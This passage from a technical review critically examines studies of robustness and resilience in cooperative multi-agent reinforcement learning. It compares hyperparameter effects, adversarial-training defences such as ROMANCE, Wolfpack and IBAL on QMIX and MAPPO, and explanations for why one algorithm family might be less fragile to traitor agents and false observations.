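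In the second case, the drones had a shared target among obstacles, and the disturbance made the obstacles larger and more numerous. The drones still reached the target, with minor collisions. Then they started from the state left behind, without the extra obstacles, and did worse. They began close to the target, accelerated too hard, overshot it and had trouble settling. This team was robust but not resilient. (The appendix puts the two cases under each other's headings, but the descriptions and pictures are clear.)

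Li and colleagues attribute the second failure to state aliasing. The drones' recent observations looked much like ones from training but called for a slightly different response, and the policy didn't distinguish them. The drones had always started further away in training, so their position was unfamiliar, though no worse than usual. This seems closer to a failure to generalise than a failure to recover from damage.

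The resilience score has a weakness when used to compare algorithms, because each team seems to start its recovery from states produced by its own behaviour under the disturbance. A team that an attack nearly destroyed then starts from a much worse state than one the same attack barely affected, so its resilience score may be low only because its robustness was low. A fairer comparison would start all teams from the same set of damaged states.

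### Settings against algorithms

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as network size. Li and colleagues report that hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks ($p < 0.001$). They used a two-way ANOVA, which divides the variation in a task's scores into a part due to the algorithm, a part due to the setting and a remainder.

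The result is striking, but the comparison favored finding a larger effect from settings than from algorithms. The three algorithms were all established methods, and two of them, MAPPO and HAPPO, are closely related. The settings included some that few researchers would choose, such as a learning rate ten times the default, or exploration noise of size 1 for actions between −1 and 1. A bad setting can ruin any algorithm's performance, which makes the variation between settings large. Adding QMIX to the tasks with discrete actions might have increased the variation between algorithms.

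It is also unclear how the $p$-value supports the comparison. An ANOVA tests separately whether the algorithm and the setting have any effect, and both effects can be highly significant in the same task. Showing that one is larger requires a further test, which Li and colleagues don't describe. By their own count, the algorithm mattered at least as much as the settings in the other nine tasks.

Li and colleagues report that a single setting could change clean performance by up to 190%, robustness by 1,123% and resilience by 1,058%. They use an unusual scale, dividing each change by the gap between the default team's score and an untrained team's. Suppose an untrained team scores 10 under attack, the default team scores 12 and a team with a different setting scores 32. The improvement over the default is 20 points and the gap is only 2, so the change counts as 1,000%. Very large figures may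 therefore come from tasks where the default team scored little better under attack than an untrained one.

The defaults also affect the comparison between algorithms. All three algorithms used the same defaults for the general settings in every environment. Li and colleagues based these defaults largely on published code for MAPPO and HAPPO and then adjusted them in a pilot study, so MADDPG may have been at a disadvantage. Sharing defaults can be unfair because an algorithm can do badly when they don't suit it. Tuning each algorithm separately with equal effort, as Yu and colleagues did for MAPPO and QMIX, would be fairer.

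### The seven recommendations

Li and colleagues singled out seven settings. They compared each change with the default using a paired $t$-test, which checks whether the average difference between two matched sets of results is larger than chance would explain. A value of $t$ above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. They also trained teams with several changes at once and used a regression to estimate the weight of each change in the combination. A weight of 1 means the change contributes as much as it did alone, 0 means it contributes nothing, and a negative weight means larger gains alone went with smaller gains together.

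| Change | $t$ | Effect alone | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing on | 7.01 | Worse | 0.89 |
| Generalised advantage estimation off | 7.44 | Better | −0.57 |
| PopArt off | 4.84 | Better | 2.05 |
| Critic learning rate raised | 10.02 | Better | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | 6.31 | Better | −0.24 |
| More exploration (MAPPO, HAPPO) | 6.64 | Better | −0.66 |
| Early stopping | 6.16 | Better | not included |

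**Parameter sharing** means that all agents use one network instead of one each. It speeds up training because every agent's experience improves the same network, but makes it harder for agents to learn different roles. It may also help an attacker, since every agent has the shared network's weaknesses. On average, sharing worsened clean performance, robustness and resilience.

The published test of parameter sharing has a problem with its sample size, though. The $t$-tests for settings that apply to all three algorithms use 162 pairs of results, which fits 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures. The tests for settings found only in MAPPO and HAPPO use 108 pairs, which fits two algorithms. HAPPO can't share parameters, so the test of sharing should also use 108 pairs, but Li and colleagues report 162.

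The advice on when to share is also inconsistent. Li and colleagues explain in the main text that sharing hurts in traffic because the junctions need different strategies, but in the appendix they find that it helps there because the agents are alike. They finally recommend sharing among similar agents and not among different ones, which is reasonable, but a researcher would still have to try both.

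**Generalised advantage estimation**, or GAE, is a way to calculate the advantage. It starts from the critic's error at each step and adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$V$ is the critic's estimate of the expected return. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage depends on the critic's estimate one step ahead, and with $\lambda = 1$ it depends on the rewards the team received. The default here was 0.95. Li and colleagues suggest that GAE did badly because rewards in their tasks are hard to predict, so the critic's errors distort the advantage. They support this by showing that rewards vary more in a robot-hand task than in a simpler benchmark, but they didn't measure the critic's errors.

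**PopArt** continually rescales the values that the critic learns to predict, so that very large or very small rewards don't destabilize training. Li and colleagues suspect it was unnecessary because the rewards in their tasks already had a stable scale.

The **critic learning rate** controls how much each training update changes the critic. By default, the actor and critic both used a rate of 0.0005. Raising the critic's rate to 0.005 helped more consistently than any other change. In theory, this is because the actor learns from the critic's estimates, so it helps if the critic can catch up before the actor's policy changes again.

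**Leaky ReLU** slightly changes the function that each unit in a network applies to its input. Standard ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and a unit can get stuck outputting zero during training. Li and colleagues suggest that a disturbance may then switch the unit on unexpectedly. Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope, so units keep learning.

**Exploration** in MAPPO and HAPPO depends on the weight of the entropy bonus. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 helped on average. MADDPG explores by adding noise to its actions, and the best amount of noise varied between tasks.

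The regression raises doubts about three of these recommendations: turning GAE off, switching to Leaky ReLU and increasing the entropy bonus. All three have negative weights in combination, while lower entropy bonuses, which mean less exploration, have positive weights. Li and colleagues still recommend all three changes. The regression is not very reliable, because it estimates 27 weights from the best combinations for only 18 tasks and three algorithms. Even so, a researcher who adopts all the recommendations together has no good evidence that each one helps.

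This is little evidence about value decomposition. VDN and QMIX have no critic and no entropy bonus, so GAE, PopArt and the critic's learning rate have no direct counterpart in them. Parameter sharing, Leaky ReLU and early stopping would apply to both families.

### Early stopping

In machine learning, early stopping usually means ending training when results on separate test data stop improving. Li and colleagues use the term for choosing which version of a team to keep. They measured clean performance, robustness and resilience at regular intervals and saved the version with the highest sum of the three, instead of keeping the final version by default.

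Under this rule, the saved version can never have a lower sum than the final one, because the final one is among the candidates. The $t$-test of 6.16 therefore proves very little. Even if a team's true performance stayed constant, luck would make some measurements higher than others. If 20 measurements varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would on average be about 9 points above the true score, so early stopping would appear to help even though all 20 versions were equally good.

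On average, early stopping improved clean performance by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and resilience by 2.48%. To check how much of this improvement carries over to new episodes, a researcher could choose the stopping point on one set of episodes and measure the gains on another. Ideally, the second set would also use new attacks, since a real attacker might not use the 13 disturbances that guided the choice.

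Li and colleagues found that robustness and resilience can keep changing after clean performance has levelled off. Two teams with the same algorithm and the same clean score may therefore differ in robustness only because one trained for longer. This makes unequal training times a more serious problem in comparisons such as CuDA2, where MAPPO trained for about ten times as many steps as QMIX.

### What carries over to StarCraft

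To check their more surprising results, Li and colleagues trained MAPPO on three common benchmarks. In the particle environments, agents are dots that move on a plane. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated body. These are the average rewards over five seeds, where higher is better:

| Task | Default | GAE off | PopArt off | Sharing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
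| StarCraft, 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| Particles, Speaker-Listener | −11.48 | −11.39 | −11.39 | −11.40 |
| Particles, Spread | −27.56 | −26.12 | −31.86 | −27.25 |
| MuJoCo, Ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

The default teams here evidently shared parameters, unlike those in the main study. Giving each agent its own network cut the reward in StarCraft by 38% on 3m and by 12% on 2s3z, but raised it by more than 40% in MuJoCo. GAE and PopArt made a large difference in MuJoCo but little difference in StarCraft. Li and colleagues describe PopArt's effect in the particle environments as negligible or slightly negative, but in Spread the team did 16% worse without it.

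So the advice against sharing a network doesn't apply to StarCraft, at least for performance without attacks. Li and colleagues report no attacks on any of these teams, so a StarCraft team with a shared network might win more normal games and still be easier to attack. Most studies that compare QMIX and MAPPO use StarCraft, where the effect of these settings on robustness remains unknown.

### What tuning gained

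For each task, Li and colleagues looked for the set of hyperparameters with the best combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience. Compared with the defaults, the best sets improved clean performance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average. The researchers limited the influence of extreme results before averaging.

These gains probably overstate what tuning would achieve elsewhere. Li and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each task, and they don't mention using separate seeds or episodes to measure the result. If they chose and measured on the same evaluations, luck inflates the gains, as it does with early stopping. They also compared settings chosen for one task with defaults meant to serve all 18. No single set of defaults could suit every task, because episodes range from 80 to 1,600 steps. For instance, lower discount factors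 worked well for the robot hands and voltage control, which have short episodes.

Robustness also improved less than clean performance. Suppose an untrained team scores 0, and the default team scores 10 normally and 6 under attack. With the average gains, the tuned team would score about 15.3 normally and 8.1 under attack. Both scores are higher, but the share of clean performance kept under attack falls from 60% to 53%, so by that measure tuning would have made the team more fragile.

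A further test partly addresses the selection problem. ERNIE is a defence that penalises a policy during training if small changes to its observations change its actions too much. Li and colleagues trained ERNIE with all three backbones, once with the default settings and once with the settings they had already chosen for the undefended teams. The chosen settings improved clean performance by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. Because these settings were chosen using different teams, lucky measurements during selection can't explain the gains. The tasks and disturbances were the same, though, so the settings may still not suit new tasks or disturbances.

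Tuning produced larger gains with ERNIE than without it, possibly because ERNIE did badly with the default settings, which would leave more room for improvement and inflate the percentages. The larger gains therefore don't establish that tuning matters more for defended teams. Because the test compares tuned ERNIE with default ERNIE, it doesn't show how much the defence adds to a plain algorithm that has already been tuned.

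## Does robust training change which family holds up better?

Training a team against an attacker can change its robustness far more than tuning does. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) reports that such training raised a QMIX team's average win rate under attack from 39% to 93% across six StarCraft maps. A gain that large could hide or create a difference in robustness between value decomposition and policy gradient methods.

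The evidence is thin because researchers usually develop a defence on a single base algorithm. When Lee and colleagues tried the same defences on VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, the differences between the three almost disappeared. A later study applied the same defences to QMIX and MAPPO. MAPPO did better with the strongest defence, but the undefended teams lost too many games under the main attack to be ranked.

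### How a team trains against an attacker

Adversarial training usually follows a cycle:

1. Train the team normally until it wins most games.
2. Freeze the team's policy and train an attacker to lower its reward.
3. Freeze the attacker and continue training the team while the attacker interferes.
4. Go back to step 2 with the improved team.

The aim is a team policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against the attacker $\nu$ that hurts it most:

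$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

In step 3, the frozen attacker is part of the team's environment, so in principle VDN, QMIX and MAPPO can all train against it without any change to the algorithm.

The main danger in robust training is that the team learns to counter only one attacker. To avoid this, ROMANCE (Yuan et al., 2023) keeps a changing population of attackers and trains the team against one drawn at random. Each attacker chooses when to attack and which agent to target, then makes that agent take the action with the lowest estimated value. The training objective favours attackers that are damaging and differ from one another, and new attackers replace weak or redundant ones.

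Training against more varied attackers seems to make teams more robust. Lee and colleagues tested QMIX teams against new attackers, called EGA, of the type that ROMANCE uses in training. Teams won 69.6% of games with no defence, 77.9% after training against one attacker at a time (RARL), 81.5% after training against a randomly sampled group (RAP) and 87.5% with ROMANCE. Part of ROMANCE's lead may come from having trained against this type of attacker.

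### Three more defences

**Wolfpack training**, or WALL, prepares a team for attacks on several agents in a row. The attacker picks one agent at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest team value. It then looks for the teammates most likely to help. To do this, it calculates how much team value the forced action cost,

$$\Delta = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}})$$

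and finds the teammates whose own action values would shift most if a training step corrected for that loss. It attacks those teammates for the next three steps. A separate network predicts how the game will continue, so that the attacker can start when the total loss of team value will be large.

**Interaction-breaking training** (IBAL) is the method in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of Wolfpack's four authors. It splits the agents into two random groups in each game and makes it hard for the groups to cooperate. The attacker zeroes the parts of each agent's observation that depend most on what the other group does. It also replaces some actions in the smaller group with those that reveal least about the other group's actions. As the team gets better at winning, the attacker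 replaces actions more often.

**EIR-MAPPO** teaches agents to work out which teammate is hostile. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a hidden type, loyal or hostile, at the start of a game, with at most one hostile agent. Each loyal agent assigns a probability to every possible arrangement of types and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent gives a teammate a 10% chance of being hostile, and the teammate then retreats. If loyal agents would retreat 5% of the time in that situation and hostile ones 50%, the probability rises to 53%. A second retreat raises it to 92%.

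Li and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier defences such as RADAR, a 2021 value decomposition method by Phan and colleagues, which treat any agent as a possible adversary but do not update that suspicion during the game. They prove that, as time goes to infinity, agents that update their beliefs do at least as well against the worst adversary as agents that do not. This guarantees little in a StarCraft battle, where the adversary may do its damage before the other agents identify it.

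They report that EIR-MAPPO also resists attacks on observations, whereas the study of 18 tasks and 13 disturbances described it as vulnerable to false observations. Both could be right, because EIR-MAPPO assumes a single hostile agent. That assumption fits an attack that fools only one agent, since that agent then looks hostile to the others, but it fails when the attack fools all of them.

### Mixing up the defence and the backbone

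Some defences suit one family by design. ROMANCE and Wolfpack choose harmful actions using learned action values, which VDN and QMIX have but MAPPO lacks. EIR-MAPPO trains its actors by policy gradient. Li and colleagues' theory also suggests that the best robust policies are random, whereas VDN and QMIX agents normally act greedily. Comparing WALL on QMIX with EIR-MAPPO would therefore compare two underlying algorithms as well as two defences.

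Comparing defences across different backbones can be misleading, as results from the interaction-breaking study show. On the map 2s3z, under the interaction-breaking attack, a QMIX team won 13.5% of its games when trained with WALL and only 6.2% when trained against FGSM, so WALL did better on that backbone. A MAPPO team trained against FGSM won 45.3%, and comparing that figure with the 13.5% for QMIX with WALL would make FGSM training look like much the better defence.

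The benefit of a defence can also depend on the backbone within one family. ERNIE raised the win rate under the Wolfpack attack by 20 percentage points on QPLEX and 11 on QMIX, but the rate fell by one point on VDN. The earlier tests of ERNIE on policy gradient methods don't show which of those backbones gains most from it.

### Why a defence looks best against its own attack

A team that trains against an attack practises the situations that attack creates. In the interaction-breaking study, Lee and colleagues observed that attackers guided by QMIX's values often made agents move back and forth, while the attacker Lee's team designed made them retreat. Teammates that have learned to compensate for an agent moving back and forth may not be able to compensate for one that retreats.

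The table gives QMIX win rates from that study, averaged over six StarCraft maps. Each row is a kind of training and each column an attack:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| Against FGSM | 97% | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% |
| ROMANCE (against EGA) | 98% | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% |
| WALL (against Wolfpack) | 98% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% |
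| IBAL (against interaction-breaking) | 99% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% |

The FGSM-trained team would seem almost invulnerable if it were tested only on FGSM. WALL scored 92% under Wolfpack and also did well against FGSM and EGA, which it had not trained on, but the interaction-breaking attack reduced it to 14%. There is no reason to assume that IBAL's 86% would hold up any better against a new attack.

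Both studies tested teams on attackers generated with different random seeds from those used in training. A team therefore cannot do well just by memorising one attacker, but the test attackers still follow the same method as the training attackers. A stricter test would freeze the defended team and train a new attacker against it, which is the worst case in Li and colleagues' threat model for EIR-MAPPO.

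The attacks also differ in how many actions they replace. In the Wolfpack study, Lee and colleagues gave every attacker the same number of attack steps, but not the same number of replaced actions. On 8m, EGA replaces one action in each of four steps, for a total of four. Wolfpack replaces one action in the first step and three in each of the next three, for a total of ten. Some of Wolfpack's extra damage may come from replacing more actions rather than from choosing the right agents.

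IBAL has better support from a test with no attacker, in which Lee and colleagues removed one random unit from the team. Averaged over the six maps, undefended QMIX teams won 25% of these games, WALL teams 38% and IBAL teams 80%. The test isn't entirely independent of the training. A SMAC agent can't tell a teammate it can't see from a dead one, so hiding the two groups from each other also gives agents practice at fighting without their teammates.

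On 2s3z with one unit missing, undefended QMIX won 0% of games and IBAL won 82%. Four units can therefore beat five on that map, so ordinary teams collapsed in the earlier traitor tests partly because they had never learned to fight with one unit missing, and not only because the map leaves little margin for error.

### The same defences on VDN, QMIX and QPLEX

The appendix of the Wolfpack study repeats the main tests on VDN and QPLEX. These are average win rates over six maps:

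| Training | Attack | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95.6% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| None | EGA | 73.8% | 69.6% | 57.2% |
| None | Wolfpack | 44.1% | 39.4% | 33.1% |
| ROMANCE | None | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| ROMANCE | EGA | 90.3% | 87.5% | 86.4% |
| ROMANCE | Wolfpack | 57.9% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| WALL | None | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| WALL | EGA | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| WALL | Wolfpack | 91.0% | 93.4% | 92.6% |

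(The published QPLEX averages for ROMANCE don't match the results for the individual maps, so the figures here are recalculated. For Wolfpack, the published average is 50.8%.)

Without a defence, VDN was the most robust of the three backbones and QPLEX the least, with VDN ahead by 11 points under Wolfpack and 17 under EGA. WALL training narrowed the gap between the best and worst backbones to 2.4 points under Wolfpack and 0.9 under EGA. VDN fell from first to last under Wolfpack, but the margin is too small for the order to mean much. WALL did not reduce clean performance for any of the three.

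Even the undefended ranking is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues trained the attackers separately for each backbone. Wolfpack may also have more trouble finding the helpers in a VDN team. VDN's team value is a sum, so when the attacker changes only agent $i$'s action, every teammate's term cancels:

$$\Delta = Q_i(h_i, a_i) - Q_i(h_i, \tilde{a}_i)$$

Taken literally, the formula then predicts no shift in any teammate's values, so it gives no basis for choosing which agent to attack next. QMIX's mixer is not a plain sum, so the teammates' values still matter. If the code follows the formula, VDN's lead under Wolfpack could come from poorly chosen targets. This can't explain VDN's lead under EGA, which doesn't involve finding helpers.

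The VDN results may also come from fewer training runs than reported. Lee and colleagues state that all results come from five seeds, but most of the undefended VDN team's win rates under attack are whole or half percentages, such as 80.5% and 65.5%, as are their spreads. Two runs of 100 games would produce this pattern. The QMIX results go up in steps of 0.2 points, as expected with five runs. If the VDN results rest on only two teams per map, a five-point difference between VDN and QMIX is hard to trust.

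### The same defence on QMIX and MAPPO

IBAL's attacker doesn't use action values, so Lee and colleagues were also able to apply the defence to MAPPO, which they did on three maps. The "random" columns combine noise in one agent's observations at each step with a 30% chance that one agent takes a random action. "Breaking" refers to the interaction-breaking attack.

| Map | Training | QMIX, clean | MAPPO, clean | QMIX, random | MAPPO, random | QMIX, breaking | MAPPO, breaking |
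|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | None | 99.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% | 75.4% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| 3s_vs_3z | IBAL | 99.5% | 98.5% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 97.4% |
| 2s3z | None | 97.6% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 81.8% | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| 2s3z | IBAL | 99.5% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.9% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| 8m | None | 92.8% | 98.5% | 83.0% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| 8m | IBAL | 99.3% | 98.3% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 88.4% | 95.0% |

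Without a defence, the interaction-breaking attack reduces average win rates to 5.5% for QMIX and 6.9% for MAPPO, which is another floor effect. On 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, the attack hides teammates from each other and can also replace one unit's action at every step, which amounts to adding a traitor. With the IBAL defence, both algorithms win often enough to compare, and MAPPO leads on all three maps by 6 to 17 percentage points.

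The random disturbance is a fairer test of the undefended teams because it is the same for both and leaves their scores well above zero. Under it, MAPPO had a small average lead, doing better on two maps while QMIX did better on 8m. After IBAL training, MAPPO did better on all three maps under random disturbances.

MAPPO's lead over QMIX under the interaction-breaking attack after IBAL training is unlikely to be luck. The study reports five seeds for its main results and gives no number for MAPPO, but the published spreads suggest three QMIX runs and two MAPPO runs per map. If so, both MAPPO runs beat all three QMIX runs on each map. If the two algorithms were equally robust, the chance of that result would be one in ten on a single map and one in a thousand on all three.

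Unequal conditions are a more serious concern. The QMIX teams trained for 10 million steps, but Lee and colleagues don't say how long the MAPPO teams trained. The attacker also has to estimate, from each team's own play, how strongly the groups' actions depend on each other. In theory, if agents choose their actions separately, an attacker that knew everything they had all observed would find no such dependence. The estimate must therefore reflect what the attacker's network failed to learn from the team's history, which could differ between QMIX and MAPPO for reasons unrelated to robustness.

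With the other defences in the study, the ranking depends on the map. Lee and colleagues also trained both algorithms against random observations, random actions, FGSM and a learned observation attacker. Under the interaction-breaking attack, QMIX did better than MAPPO with all four defences on 3s_vs_3z, and MAPPO did better with all four on 2s3z and 8m. MAPPO led on every map only with IBAL.

Lee and colleagues tested every QMIX team against FGSM but report no FGSM results for MAPPO. MAPPO's clear lead in MARLSafe came under false observations of this kind, so these results don't show whether that lead survives robust training. QMIX could catch up, since training against FGSM raised its win rate under that attack from 58% to 96% on 2s3z. Running the same test on the MAPPO teams would show whether any gap remains.

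## Why might one family be less fragile than another?

In most of the StarCraft comparisons that produced a ranking, MAPPO was more robust than VDN and QMIX, but none of those studies established why. Researchers have suggested that the mixer or the critic shapes the agents' networks, and that some exploration methods prepare a team for disruptions. MAPPO's lead could also come from QMIX agents choosing between actions with nearly equal values, or from MAPPO's longer training. Each explanation leads to predictions, some of which already conflict with published results.

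### The same policy is equally exposed

If one family copes better with traitors than another, its algorithms must have learned different policies. A traitor affects its team only through what it does in the game, and its teammates respond according to their policies, without the mixer or critic that helped to train them. If a VDN team and a MAPPO team assigned the same probability to every action after every possible history, any given traitor would do exactly the same damage to both.

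A policy covers every possible history, including situations that never arise in normal play. Two teams could play identical games when nobody interferes and still react differently when a teammate runs away for no reason. Equal win rates, or even identical replays, therefore don't show that two teams have the same policy.

False observations can expose a further difference, because they may contain values that no real game produces. Suppose that in real games two agents see an enemy only at a distance of 0.2 or 0.8, and should fire only at 0.2. The first agent fires at any distance below 0.5, and the second at any distance below 0.25. They behave identically in these games, with or without a traitor. But an attacker can stop the second agent from firing by adding 0.06 to the observed distance, and would have to add 0.3 to stop the first.

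Both networks earn the same reward in training, so the reward does not favor either cut-off. The loss function, exploration or chance may determine where the cut-off falls. One family could therefore resist false observations better even if both families' teams play the same way in normal games.

Reward poisoning falls outside this argument. It corrupts learning itself, so the algorithm matters directly.

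### Robustness as a failure to cooperate

A team can look robust because it never learned a risky but rewarding way to cooperate. In the following game, agent 1 picks S or H, agent 2 picks 1 or 2 at the same time, and the table gives the team's reward:

| | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks S | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks H | 6 | 5 |

If both agents explore at random, all four outcomes turn up equally often, and VDN has to fit them with a sum of two values, one from each agent. In the best fit, agent 1's value for H is 0.5 higher than its value for S, because the row averages are 5.5 for H and 5 for S. The fitted team values are 7.75 for S1, 2.25 for S2, 8.25 for H1 and 2.75 for H2. The VDN team therefore plays H1 and earns 6, whereas a method that finds the best joint action plays S1 and earns 10.

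Now let one agent turn traitor and pick whatever hurts most:

| Team | Clean reward | Agent 2 is the traitor | Agent 1 is the traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, playing H1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| A method that finds S1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

When agent 2 turns traitor, the VDN team keeps 83% of its clean reward and the S1 team keeps nothing. By that measure VDN is far more robust, but only because it learned a policy with a lower clean reward, 6 instead of 10. If agent 2 is a traitor in a share $q$ of games, the S1 team averages $10(1-q)$ and the VDN team averages $6-q$, so S1 is the better policy until $q$ reaches 4/9, or about 44%. When agent 1 turns traitor, both teams score 6, because the loyal agent 2 has the same policy in both.

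QMIX can't represent this game either, because its mixer must never lower the team value when an agent's own value rises. If agent 1 values S at least as highly as H, the mixer has to rate S2 at least as high as H2, but the true rewards are 0 and 5. If agent 1 values H at least as highly as S, the mixer has to rate H1 at least as high as S1, but the true rewards are 6 and 10. *QMIX* (2018), the original conference paper, states the general rule that QMIX can't perfectly represent a value function in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time step.

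This doesn't determine which action a QMIX team would choose. If all outcomes are equally frequent, the closest table with H ranked first has a total squared error of 8, compared with 12.5 for the closest with S ranked first. A team whose mixer could take any permitted shape would therefore choose H, as a VDN team does. A real mixer is a small network and may not reach the closest table.

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, give an example with three actions per agent in which they did train QMIX on equally frequent outcomes:

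| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

QMIX estimated the best joint action, A with A, at only 6.08, and C with C at 11.87, so its team would play C with C and earn 10. (The squared errors of its estimates add up to about 116, but a table that obeys the mixer's restriction could reduce the total to about 67.) In this game, the mistake makes the team less fragile and lowers its reward in normal play by only 0.4. A traitor can't reduce the team's reward of 10, but could reduce the reward of a team that plays A with A from 10.4 to 0.

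### How exploration changes the game

The result for VDN depends on both agents exploring at random. If agent 2 picks action 1 with probability $p$, VDN fits agent 1's values to averages of $10p$ for S and $5+p$ for H, so S has the higher value once $p$ exceeds 5/9. Agent 2 soon learns to favour action 1, which is the better choice whatever agent 1 does. If it then acts at random in half of all steps, it still picks action 1 in 75% of all steps, which gives S a value of 7.5 and H a value of 5.75. An ordinary VDN run, in which random actions become rarer over time, would probably settle on S1.

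A policy gradient method starts in much the same way. While agent 2 still picks at random, H has the higher average reward, so training first pushes agent 1 slightly towards H. The push reverses once agent 2 passes the same threshold of 5/9. Both families could easily finish at S1 in this game, which would leave them equally exposed to a traitor.

Mahajan and colleagues show how much exploration can matter when the mixer's restriction stays the same. Their method, MAVEN, gives QMIX agents a shared random signal at the start of each episode, so that the team tries one joint plan at a time. In a ten-step game, QMIX got stuck at a total payoff of 10, while MAVEN reached the maximum of 13. They also prove that, in a certain class of games, raising QMIX's rate of random actions within a fixed training time lowers the guaranteed chance of learning the best action. The VDN calculation also suggests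 that more random exploration can hurt, since S loses only when agent 2 acts almost entirely at random.

Rashid and colleagues point out that policy gradient methods can get stuck in poor solutions too, so the problem is not limited to value decomposition. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on a repeated game in which the best joint action earns 10 per step, a safe one earns 2, and a mismatch can cost 25 or more. Over 25 steps, every algorithm, including VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG, ended with about 50 points instead of 250. A traitor could reduce such a team's score to zero, but could make a team playing for 250 lose 625 points.

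A policy that earns less isn't always safer, though. In a second game from the same study, the best joint action earns 11 per step. MAPPO reached 7 in every run, and VDN and QMIX averaged 7 with large differences between runs. A single traitor can bring the team down to −30 whether it was earning 7 or 11.

In the published StarCraft results, value decomposition shows no advantage over MAPPO against traitors. MARLSafe's traitor test found no detectable difference, and MAPPO did better in BLAST, the backdoor study. If the families differed mainly because some teams hadn't learned to cooperate, value decomposition should have looked better whenever its restriction prevented that learning. Nearly all the teams won almost every normal game, so a large failure to cooperate is unlikely. One family could still have learned a riskier way of winning, because win rates near 100% leave little room for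 such a difference to show.

### The mixer and the critic

In MARLSafe, MAPPO outperformed QMIX under false observations. Because the agents' networks had identical structures, Guo and colleagues inferred that the difference came from training, and suspected the mixer or the critic. Attributing the difference to training is reasonable if the networks were also the same size. But the algorithms also differ in their loss functions, their exploration and how they reuse experience, and these might also have contributed.

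The mixer can certainly shape an agent's network. During training, the team's error reaches agent $i$ through the mixer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q_{tot}} \cdot \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}$$

The last factor is always 1 in VDN. In QMIX it depends on the state, so an agent may receive strong corrections in some situations and hardly any in others. Where the factor is small, the agent's values might stay inaccurate, and a slight change in its observation might reorder them. This mechanism is plausible, but MARLSafe doesn't show that it caused QMIX's losses.

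If the mixer were responsible, VDN should behave differently from QMIX under attack, but the evidence for this is mixed. In BLAST, which of the two held up better depended on the map. In the Wolfpack study, undefended VDN teams did somewhat better than QMIX teams, and QPLEX, which has the most flexible mixer of the three, did worst. That order fits the idea that flexible mixers produce more fragile agents, but the VDN figures may rest on only two teams per map.

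Testing two simpler algorithms would isolate the cause. Independent Q-learning (IQL) trains each agent's values without a mixer, and independent PPO (IPPO) is MAPPO with a critic that has only local information. If the mixer makes QMIX fragile, IQL should resist false observations better than QMIX does. If the centralised critic protects MAPPO, IPPO should be less resistant than MAPPO. MARLSafe tested neither IQL nor IPPO, although the EPyMARL library it used contains both.

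Within the policy gradient family, MAPPO and HAPPO did better than MADDPG when observations were false. Li and colleagues attribute this to a centralised critic, which they say makes training more efficient and the agents more tolerant of noise. But MADDPG also has a centralised critic, which learns from all agents' observations and actions, so having one can't explain the difference.

One family may be less fragile than another because of the type of critic it uses. MAPPO's actor learns from the results of its own actions, while MADDPG's actor is adjusted towards actions the critic rates higher. If the critic overrates an action in some situation, MADDPG trains the actor to take it. This could make MADDPG's actors respond erratically to unusual observations, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

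QMIX also learns from information that the agents lack when they act, because its mixer uses the full state during training. Team-wide information alone therefore can't explain MAPPO's lead over QMIX.

### Noise during training

An agent that has trained among unreliable teammates may cope better when one of them misbehaves. The algorithms differ in how much unreliability they create:

- **MADDPG** adds random noise to each action, usually throughout training.
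- **MAPPO and HAPPO** start out with nearly random policies. The entropy bonus slows the loss of randomness, but by the end the agents often act almost predictably.
- **VDN and QMIX** agents take the action with the highest value, except for a share of random actions that shrinks as training goes on.

Li and colleagues use this to explain why MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions than MAPPO and HAPPO. Their added claim that MADDPG's trained policies keep some randomness is doubtful, because a MADDPG actor outputs a single action, and any randomness would have to come from noise that the tester leaves switched on. The more convincing version of the explanation is that each actor learned to work with teammates whose actions were always slightly off.

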